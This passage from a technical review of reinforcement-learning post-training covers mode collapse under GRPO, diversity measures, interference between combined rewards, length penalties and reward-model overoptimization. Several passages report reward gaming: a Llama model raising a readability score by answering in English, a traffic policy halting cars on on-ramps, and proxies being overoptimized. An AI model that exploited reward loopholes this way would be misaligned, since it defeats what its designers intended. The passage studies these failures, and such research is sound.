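| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit a truth table | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the missing variety GRPO removed and how much the model never had. The gains also depended on settings such as group size. On causal graphs, recovery reached only 17.6% with groups of four, barely better than plain GRPO, presumably because four answers give a very rough estimate of how common each one is.

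Sinha and colleagues isolated the drift in a smaller experiment, using a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with more paths, so a failure to explore can't explain the drift. With inverse probability scaling, the model kept visiting both about equally. It still used only a few of the paths to each, because the scaling protects variety only among outcomes the experimenter has defined. The same limit applies to pictures, since no two are identical and every picture in a group would get the same scaling unless the experimenter first sorted them into kinds, such as breeds.

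### Checking whether training missed its optimum

When the objective includes a KL penalty, an experimenter can measure how far the trained model $p$ is from the optimum $p^*$. The identity behind exponential tilting, which *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) also derives, gives the distance as

$$D(p\,\|\,p^*)=D(p\,\|\,p_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_p[r]+\log Z.$$

The experimenter can estimate the normalizing constant $Z$ from scored reference outputs. In the example with equal scores and $\beta=0.02$, $\log Z$ is 47.70. A model that writes only kind A has a KL of 2.41 nats from the reference model and an average score of 1, so its distance from the optimum is $2.41-50+47.70$, or about 0.11 nats.

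That is a very small number for the complete loss of a kind. *CoDMD* (2026) derives the general rule that a model that keeps only one mode is at a distance of minus the log of that mode's share, here $-\log 0.9$. Multiplied by $\beta$, this distance lowers the penalized score by 0.002, too little to notice in a training log. An even split between A and B is 0.51 nats from the optimum, so a model that has lost B entirely does better on this objective than one that writes both equally often.

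The distance is small because it averages over the trained model's own outputs, which never include kind B. This direction is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the optimum's outputs instead and becomes infinite if the model never writes B. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree because a sufficiently flexible model that fully minimizes either divergence to a given target reaches it. Both views can be right, since the direction makes no difference at the optimum, but developers rarely train to convergence, and before then reverse KL exerts little pressure to recover a lost kind.

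*Beyond Mode Collapse* calls forward KL intractable as a training objective because it requires samples from the optimum. Getting enough samples for a test is much easier. With a pass-or-fail score and a weak penalty, the optimum is almost exactly the reference model with its failures removed, so at a pass rate of 10%, 2,000 draws from the reference model give about 200 usable samples. More draws are needed when the score is file size. If file sizes have a standard deviation of 15 kB and $\beta$ is 7.5 kB, reweighting 10,000 reference pictures is about as informative as drawing 180 directly from the optimum.

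The experimenter can then compare the share of each kind in the reference model, the optimum and the trained model. The table shows how the three causes would look in the example, using the drift calculated above for a 99% pass rate:

| Objective | B's share of passing answers before training | At the optimum | After training | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B scores 0.1 less, $\beta=0.02$ | 10% | 0.07% | 0.07% | the optimum is concentrated |
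| Equal scores, no penalty | 10% | any share | 0.4% | ties drifted apart |
| Equal scores, $\beta=0.02$ | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | training missed the optimum |

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows why the comparison is necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2, scoring either number 1.0 if it was in the right format and anything else 0.0. They repeated the training with several penalty weights and seeds. All but one of the models trained without MARA ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the reference model. Many of those trained with MARA wrote both numbers about equally often.

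GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their claim about the objective, but their own formula suggests a different explanation. When 1 and 2 score equally, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that writes only one number has missed the optimum unless the reference model hardly ever wrote the other. This is clearest for the minority of runs that settled on 2, since the optimum favours 1. MARA may have helped by strengthening the pull toward a mixture, even though the original optimum was already mixed.

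### Solution collapse under checkable rewards

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from a program that checks answers.) Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five types of problem with many correct answers, including colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing Python code. For each answer, a program reports whether it is correct and which kind of solution it is. No second model has to judge whether two answers really differ.

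Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are of different kinds. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that are of kind $c$, this is

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

The value for the 9 to 1 mixture is $1-0.81-0.01=0.18$. With a pass-or-fail score, tilting leaves this value unchanged at every penalty weight, so any decrease during training must come from drift or from failure to reach the optimum.

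The number of problems that Qwen2.5-3B could solve in more than one way fell in 14 of 15 comparisons when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained it with three algorithms on the five types of problem, using five seeds. In the worst case, it fell from 73 of 128 Python test problems before training to as few as 22 afterwards. They attribute this to the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, and add that the loss is hard to reverse. If other answers outnumber kind B by 240 to 1, only about 6% of groups of 16 answers would include kind B, and the other groups would provide no information about it for training.

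To prevent this, they store one correct answer of each kind as soon as the model finds it, and keep training on all the stored answers equally often. On a half-billion-parameter model, their main version solved 90% more problems within eight tries than a standard variant of GRPO and had 1.9 times the effective number of solution kinds. Storing answers isn't enough by itself, because the model kept fewer kinds when they replayed each kind in proportion to how often the model had found it. This was clearest on graph colouring, arithmetic and a task about choosing ingredients.

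They also tried KL penalties of various weights. Stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered the number of problems solved. At the optimum, the penalty weight would affect only how often the model passes, not the mixture of passing answers, so the weakly penalized runs probably hadn't reached their optimum. On average, the penalty matched the variety of replay only by producing fewer correct answers, but it did better than replay on Python and the ingredients task, where the starting model already had a wide range of solutions.

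The team also tested whether the extra variety was useful. They took eight answers from a model, removed one option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid alternative. An answer with a probability of one in a billion counts toward full support, but it wouldn't help here because it would almost never be among the eight.

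Larger commercial models are also very repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved 128 hard graph-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions each, 512 attempts found between one and four. These results show a lack of variety but not necessarily mode collapse, because outsiders can't sample the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

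### How measures of variety mislead

Entropy is the average negative log-probability of an output. A language model that always gives the same solution, in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 6.9 nats, while one that gives two different solutions equally often, each in a fixed wording, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Random noise also has very high entropy, so an image model that has collapsed to producing static would appear extremely varied by this measure.

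Counting short word sequences has the same weakness. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO on a learned reward and measured the variety of its outputs in three ways. Variety of word sequences rose by 20%, variety of meaning, as measured by a neural network, fell by 12%, and the average number of functionally different answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

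Higher accuracy raises the number of distinct correct kinds in a fixed number of draws, which can hide a loss of diversity. In the drift example, the average number of passing kinds in 16 draws rises from 0.93 before training to 1.06 once 99% of answers pass, while the probability that two passing answers differ falls from 0.18 to 0.008. Counting kinds among the same number of passing answers from each model, such as 50, removes the effect of accuracy.

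The measure that d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer, the probability that two answers differ, also has a weakness, because rare kinds of answer barely affect it. If one kind has a share of 92% and eight others have 1% each, the probability is 0.153. If seven of the rare kinds vanish and the eighth takes their share, it falls only to 0.147. An experimenter who cares about rare kinds should also report how many of them survive.

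Many picture experiments have no list of kinds, so they rely on distances between pictures in an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent each picture. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* how much the choice of network and formula matters. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore, a learned preference score, and compared GRPO with their own method, DRIFT, which changes three things. It draws twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones, which leaves out extreme scores. It also adds random noise to the network's representation of the prompt, and it gives pictures a capped bonus for differing from others in the group.

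The table gives the variety of each model's pictures as a percentage of the original model's. DreamSim and CLIP are networks used to measure distances between pictures. Recall estimates how much of the original model's range a model still covers, and the Vendi score is the effective number of different pictures. CADS is a sampling method that adds variety without training.

| Method | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi | PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 |
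|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 51% | 41% | 20% | 47% | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 56% | 41% | 29% | 55% | 0.55 |
| DRIFT | 76% | 53% | 30% | 57% | 0.92 |
| CADS | 104% | 108% | 66% | 105% | 0.23 |

DRIFT reaches a higher reward than GRPO and keeps more variety on every measure, so the improvement is real, but its size is less certain. DRIFT looks best on DreamSim, which its training uses to reward variety, and is hardly better than GRPO with a KL penalty on recall and the Vendi score. CADS appears more varied than the original model on three measures, but it covers only about two thirds of the original range, as measured by recall. It probably produces pictures unlike the original model's while missing some that the original could make.

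Liu and colleagues attribute collapse to two causes. The objective's optimum shrinks toward a single best picture as the penalty approaches zero, and the model trains on its own samples. Their experiments don't separate these causes because they don't compare the trained models with the tilted distribution. It is also unclear which cause DRIFT corrects. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the variety bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but in their formula the bonus for a complete run depends on how much the finished picture differs from the others. An unusual picture's bonus could therefore outweigh a slightly lower preference score, in which case DRIFT has changed the objective as well as the training.

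In a file-size experiment, the reweighted reference pictures provide a baseline for embedding distances, as they did for prompt match. Small-file training smooths every coat and empties every background, so the distances may shrink even if all nine smooth-coated breeds survive. For example, the average distance between pictures might be 0.50 for the reference model, 0.42 for the reference pictures reweighted to an average of 70 kB, and 0.25 for a trained model with the same average file size. Sorting the pictures by breed would then show whether the further drop of 0.17 reflects missing breeds or a uniform style.

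## Combining objectives and finding the cause of interference

Measuring reward interference requires training on each objective alone as well as jointly, but many papers compare the jointly trained model only with the untrained one. If joint training raises a score by 5 points and training on that score alone would have raised it by 15, this comparison misses the interference.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) include a single-objective run in *MO-GRPO*. They trained language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards: BLEURT, a learned score for accuracy, and jReadability, a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. One model, Sarashina, started with a BLEURT score of 0.66. Training on BLEURT alone raised it to 0.70, while training on the sum of the two rewards lowered it to 0.62. The interference, measured as the gap between the two trained models, was therefore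 0.08, twice the drop from the untrained model.

Interference can have four causes. The objectives may really conflict: if a problem takes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, no model can solve it in 4,000. One reward may vary on a much larger scale than the other and dominate the sum. One may be much easier, so that the model satisfies it early at the expense of the other. Finally, adding and normalizing the rewards may discard information that the model could have learned from. Each cause has its own test:

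| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real trade-off | Reweight scored reference outputs toward both objectives | Even the best reweighting loses about as much as the trained model |
| Unequal scales | Divide each reward by a constant, its standard deviation in the reference model | The loss mostly disappears |
| Information lost in the sum | With the scales already equal, normalize each reward separately within each group | The loss shrinks further |
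| Unequal difficulty | Lower the easy reward's weight as it nears its maximum, or pay it only when the output meets the hard objective | The hard score recovers while the easy one stays about as high |

The test for scales has to come before the test for lost information, because normalizing each reward separately changes both at once.

### Real trade-offs and the covariance rule

An experimenter can predict a trade-off before training from how the two scores vary together in the reference model. Tilting toward a score $r_1$ multiplies each output's probability by $w=e^{r_1/\beta}/Z$, which averages 1 over the reference model's outputs. The average of a second score $r_2$ therefore changes by

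$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_2]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w\,r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_2]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p_0}(w,r_2).$$

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove this identity, as do Monteiro Paes and colleagues. When the tilt is weak, $w$ is close to $1+(r_1-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_1])/\beta$, which gives the first-order rule

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r_2]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r_2]\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_0}(r_1,r_2).$$

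If high values of $r_1$ tend to come with low values of $r_2$, optimizing $r_1$ lowers $r_2$.

The rule is exact at any strength if the two scores follow a joint bell curve. Let their standard deviations be $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and their correlation $\rho$. Tilting raises the average of $r_1$ by $\sigma_1^2/\beta$ and changes the average of $r_2$ by $\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2/\beta$. The KL is $K=\sigma_1^2/(2\beta^2)$, so $\sigma_1/\beta=\sqrt{2K}$ and the two changes are

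$$\sigma_1\sqrt{2K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\,\sigma_2\sqrt{2K}.$$

With a correlation of −0.3 and $K=2$, the first score rises by 2 standard deviations and the second falls by 0.6.

With the same numbers, suppose the experimenter rewards the sum of both scores, each measured in its own standard deviations, and keeps the same penalty weight. Each score now rises by 2 from its own reward and falls by 0.6 because of the other, a net gain of 1.4. Each ends up 0.6 lower than if the model had trained on it alone, and this interference would occur even with a perfect training method.

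The single-objective and joint runs should use the same penalty weight, not the same KL. At a fixed penalty weight, two uncorrelated scores don't interfere, so if each rises by 2 in its own run, each also rises by 2 in the joint run. But the joint run then uses 4 nats of KL, while each single-objective run uses 2. If the experimenter held the joint run to 2 nats, each score would rise by only 1.4, and unrelated objectives would seem to conflict.

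For language models, the experimenter should calculate the covariance separately for each prompt. Suppose a model averages 1,000 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% right, but averages 6,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 20% right. Short answers are more often correct overall, but among answers to the same hard problem, the longer ones may be correct more often. A reward for brevity would then lower accuracy on the hard problems.

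Whether adding an objective helps or hurts also depends on the task. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained a small vision-language model to name aircraft types and pet breeds. Adding a reward for keeping the written reasoning to ten characters or fewer raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5% on aircraft and from 86.8% to 87.5% on pets. Longer reasoning generally went with lower accuracy on these tasks, so both the length reward and the accuracy reward favored shorter reasoning.

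The first-order rule can fail when optimization is strong. A reward for short answers might first remove rambling and raise accuracy, then remove necessary steps and lower it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the second score's average changes direction at most once as the tilt gets stronger. This is true if the second score rises and then falls as the first increases, which is probably a common pattern. If the second score rises and falls repeatedly, its average can change direction more than once. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the more basic problem that a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour can break down in situations the original model almost never reached. In its traffic simulation, a policy that scored well on a proxy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

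Reweighting the reference outputs by $e^{(r_1+a r_2)/\beta}$ for several values of $a$ and $\beta$ gives the best combinations of the two scores at each KL, within the range the sample covers. This doesn't rely on the first-order approximation. A trained model that comes close to these combinations is limited by a real trade-off between the scores. If it falls well short, a better way of combining the rewards could help.

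### Unequal scales

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of outputs, often between 4 and 16, and adds up each output's rewards to get a total $R_i$. The advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

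A reward that varies more has more influence on the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, in a large group, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\ne k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this is just $\sigma_k/\sigma$. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. An experimenter who added file size in kilobytes, with a standard deviation of 15, to brightness, with one of 0.1, would be training on file size almost exclusively.

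In the Japanese experiment, readability varied more than BLEURT throughout training. When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them, BLEURT rose to 0.69, close to the 0.70 of the single-objective run, and readability still improved from 0.70 to 0.76. Dividing by constants estimated once from older data worked nearly as well, so most of the interference came from the rewards' different scales.

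A loophole in the reward can make a scale problem worse. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by writing in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. In a similar experiment on translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of the Llama model's outputs that were not in Chinese from 15% to 69%. A large penalty for output in the wrong language cut this to 1% and raised GRPO's BLEURT score from 0.62 to 0.70, close to the 0.71 that separate normalization achieved with the same penalty. In this case, fixing the reward removed most of the damage without changing how GRPO normalizes.

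*CorrGRPO* changes only the denominator of GRPO's formula. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In the paper's example, one of three rewards supplies 14.17 of the total variance of 15.55, or 91%. The paper replaces the covariances with correlations, so every reward that varies counts equally in the denominator. But the numerator is still the plain sum, so a reward with a large scale still determines which outputs in a group get the highest advantages. File size in kilobytes, for example, would still outweigh brightness.

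Equal scales aren't always desirable. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle paths, points out that dividing by the standard deviation can distort the priorities a designer built into the reward scales. For example, a designer might subtract 10 for a collision and 1 for a sudden stop, but GRPO trains as strongly on a group of plans that differ only in sudden stops as on a group that differ only in collisions.

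### Information lost when GRPO normalizes the sum

*GDPO* gives a simple example of lost information. Suppose GRPO draws two outputs for a prompt, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. For the first group, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by $n-1$) is 0.707, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0-0.5}{0.707}=-0.707,\qquad\frac{1-0.5}{0.707}=0.707.$$

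The second group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.414, which gives $-1/1.414$ and $1/1.414$, again −0.707 and 0.707. So the model learns equally strongly from an output that is better on both objectives and from one that is better on only one.

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Totals | GRPO advantages | Rewards that differ | GDPO advantages |
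|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | one | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | both | −1.414, 1.414 |

GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, so their overall size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. This leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged.

In this example, the second output is better in both groups, so GRPO loses only the strength of the preference, not its direction. The loss matters because strength affects how much each group influences the shared network. GDPO also loses information in some cases. If one output earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, the separate advantages cancel when the weights are equal, and both outputs get zero, as they do under GRPO.

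Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO's formula also distinguishes the two groups, with advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 for one and −1 and 1 for the other. But it failed when *GDPO* tested it on tool calling, in which a model asks other software for help in a fixed format. The rewards were 0 or 1 for the format and −3 to 3 for correctness. The table gives averages over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

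| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

*GDPO* attributes the failure to unstable training, but the unequal scales may explain it. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from groups in which only the format differs. Without the division, those groups have little influence next to groups whose correctness scores are several points apart.

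*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), however, found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved results with a noisy learned reward, because dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial differences between outputs into large advantages. The change made little difference with exact rewards of 0 or 1 for mathematics answers.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO also varies. *CorrGRPO* trained models to write code with seven rewards and tested them on four benchmarks. The average pass rates of GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With 7 billion parameters, GDPO's was 1.6 points higher.

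### Unequal difficulty and the 4,000-token limit

*GDPO* also trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps. An answer earned 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. On the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, and did so further under GDPO than under GRPO.

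The clearest loss was on AIME, a difficult US competition for high-school students. The table shows accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

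A real trade-off probably explains part of the fall. Before training, the 7B model went over the limit on 86% of its AIME answers, so it had to learn to solve the problems with much less reasoning. Its average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 68.3% with GRPO and 68.8% with GDPO. The trade-off alone can't explain the gap between the two methods on AIME, since GDPO was more accurate with fewer long answers. However, that gap is 2.9 percentage points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

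The experiment has no run on correctness alone, so it doesn't measure interference directly. Such a run might have raised AIME accuracy above 55.4%, in which case the interference would be larger than the table suggests.

Giving the easy reward a lower weight had little effect. With GRPO, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.5 left the share of long AIME answers from the 7B model at about 2%. Only a weight of 0.25 raised it clearly, to 4.9%. One possible reason is that when all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they differ only in the length reward, so its weight cancels out in GRPO's formula, as the factor of 500 did in the ByteDance code.

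Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length weight 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Some of the improvement to 57.7% may come from allowing more long answers.

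The covariance rule shows why the condition helps. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $s$ be 1 for an answer within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The conditional reward is $cs$, and since $c^2=c$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,cs)=\mathbb{E}[cs]-\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[cs]=\mathbb{E}[cs]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[c])\ge 0.$$

This is true for any distribution of answers, so tilting toward the conditional reward can never make correct answers to a problem less likely. Tilting toward an unconditional length reward may make them less likely.

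### When the easy reward is nearly saturated

Normalizing each reward separately can give too much influence to a reward that has almost reached its maximum. Suppose a group has 16 answers, eight of them correct, and only one answer, which is correct, is over the length limit. The length reward averages 0.94 and hardly varies, so dividing by its standard deviation gives the long answer a length advantage of −3.87, while its correctness advantage is only 1.

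Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a correction called SA-MRPO. They normalize each reward separately, as GDPO does, but multiply its weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$. Here $s_k$ is the reward's average in the batch as a share of its possible range, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Treating the 16 answers as the whole batch gives these advantages, before any rescaling across the batch:

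| Answers | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, length paid only if correct | SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, within the limit | 1.13 | 1.26 | 2.13 | 0.63 |
| 1 correct, over the limit | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 8 wrong, within the limit | −0.88 | −0.74 | −1.88 | −0.56 |

GDPO pushes the model away from the long correct answer much harder than from any of the wrong answers. SA-MRPO and the conditional reward both make the long correct answer's advantage positive.

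Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards for correctness and brevity, using three seeds per method. Average correctness was 0.448 with GDPO and 0.533 with SA-MRPO at $\gamma=0.75$, but the length reward fell from 0.997 to 0.923. SA-MRPO therefore traded some brevity for accuracy, and the result doesn't show how much more accurate it would be at equal length. A comparison with SAW, another method that adjusts the weights during training, is better suited to measuring that. Both methods produced answers of about 855 tokens on four benchmarks, and average accuracy was 49.9% for SA-MRPO and 47.4% for SAW. This difference could be chance, because each method had only two or three runs and the standard deviation between runs was about 2 points.

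Wang and colleagues also derive a condition for when one reward pushes another down. Let $g_c$ and $g_l$ be the gradients for correctness and length on the same batch, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each fastest, and let $w_c$ and $w_l$ be the current weights. A small step along the combined gradient works against correctness if

$$w_l\,g_c\cdot g_l<-w_c\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2.$$

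Suppose the weights are equal, both gradients have norm 1, and the cosine between them is −0.3. The left side is then −0.3 and the right side is −1, so the step still favours correctness. If the gradient of the length objective has norm 4 instead, the left side is −1.2 and the step works against correctness. A mild conflict can therefore do harm when one gradient is much larger than the other. The condition covers only the first small step on one batch, but an experimenter can check it repeatedly during training.

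### Length penalties that collapse training

A length penalty can cause far more damage than a trade-off requires. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the reward. They count a run as collapsed if accuracy falls well below its peak and stays there while the reasoning becomes very short. All eight runs that penalized the length of wrong answers on a continuous scale collapsed. The table shows some of their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, after 1,200 steps (1,000 for the run on correctness alone):

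| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Correctness, minus a penalty for the length of every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Correctness, plus a bonus for short correct answers, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same reward, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same bonus, plus a length penalty of weight 0.01 on wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |

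The run trained only on correctness serves as a control, which the 4,000-token experiment lacks. It shows that training by itself didn't lower accuracy, and that answers became 26% shorter without any reward for brevity.

A weight of 0.01 can do this much harm because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose it draws two wrong answers, of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 times the length as a share of an 8,192-token maximum. The rewards differ by only 0.0012, but the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707, the same as if one answer were right and the other wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula for two answers gives advantages of this size however small the difference in length, although they write that the advantage goes to infinity as the lengths become equal. Groups with no correct answer come mostly from the hardest problems, so the pressure to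 be brief is probably strongest where the model most needs to reason at length.

The paper's formula for the penalty on wrong answers contradicts its text, which weakens the evidence. The formula is $-0.01(1-\ell/L)$, where $\ell$ is the length and $L$ the maximum. It penalizes short wrong answers the most, while the text describes the opposite. This may be a misprint. The run that penalized every answer also collapsed, and its formula is unambiguous.

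Training with the bonus for short correct answers collapsed with only one of two seeds. A real trade-off can't explain that collapse, because a bonus given only for correct answers never makes correct answers less likely at the optimum. The weight of the bonus cancels in groups where every answer is correct, so easy problems push the model strongly toward ever shorter answers. The habit of answering briefly may then carry over to harder problems. A yes-or-no length limit is safer in this respect because it stops pushing answers to be shorter once they all fit within the limit.

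Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, keeps the bonus for correct answers but measures length against a budget based on recent correct answers, and it reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, nearly matching the accuracy of the correctness-only run with answers about half as long. Most of the damage in the collapsed runs was therefore avoidable.

### Corrupted length rewards

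Interference can also come from errors in a reward. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of answers. A hash of the text, which is effectively a random number calculated from it, decided which ones. The corruption therefore had nothing to do with whether an answer was correct or long. They used a 3-billion-parameter model whose correctness rose by 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points when the length reward was accurate. The table shows how much correctness each method lost compared with its own uncorrupted run:

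| Method | 10% of length rewards corrupted | 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.2 points | 5.9 points |
| DVAO, which sets weights from the rewards' variance | 0.2 points | 10.2 points |
| SAW | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | gained 0.1 points | 2.1 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but DVAO lost nearly all its gains from training.

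Broken ties may be part of the explanation. Every answer of up to 1,000 tokens earned the full length reward, so groups of short answers would normally tie on length, and only correctness would affect the advantages. With four answers per group, corrupting 30% of the rewards breaks such a tie about 75% of the time ($1-0.7^4-0.3^4$). Normalizing each reward separately then gives the random difference as much influence as a real one. A bug in a length counter that affected only some answers could have the same effect, and an experimenter who didn't check the counter might mistake the result for a trade-off between brevity and correctness.

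## Training a reward model on a known objective

An experimenter can study the errors of learned rewards under controlled conditions by using a program as the gold objective, fitting a reward model to the program's labels, and training the generator on that reward model. Plotting the reward model's proxy score and the program's gold score against the generator's KL divergence from its initial state then shows where the proxy stops tracking the gold objective.

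### The 2022 experiment and its two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design because collecting enough human judgements to fit such curves would have been expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold objective was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

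With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and $R$ for the gain in gold score over the starting model, two formulas describe the average rise and fall of the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rise steeper, and a larger $\beta$ makes the fall start earlier. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small KL.

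Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. The gain returns to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a best-of-n experiment on file size gives $\alpha=20$ kB and $\beta=4$ kB. The real saving peaks at 25 kB when the KL divergence reaches 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per picture. An experimenter who stopped at 300 draws would see no fall and might conclude that the proxy was safe.

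Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Results for a single question are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so a learned gold model can evidently be wrong too.

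### Noise and extrapolation

A noisy proxy doesn't by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the real saving $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Among outputs with a given proxy gain, the average real gain is the share

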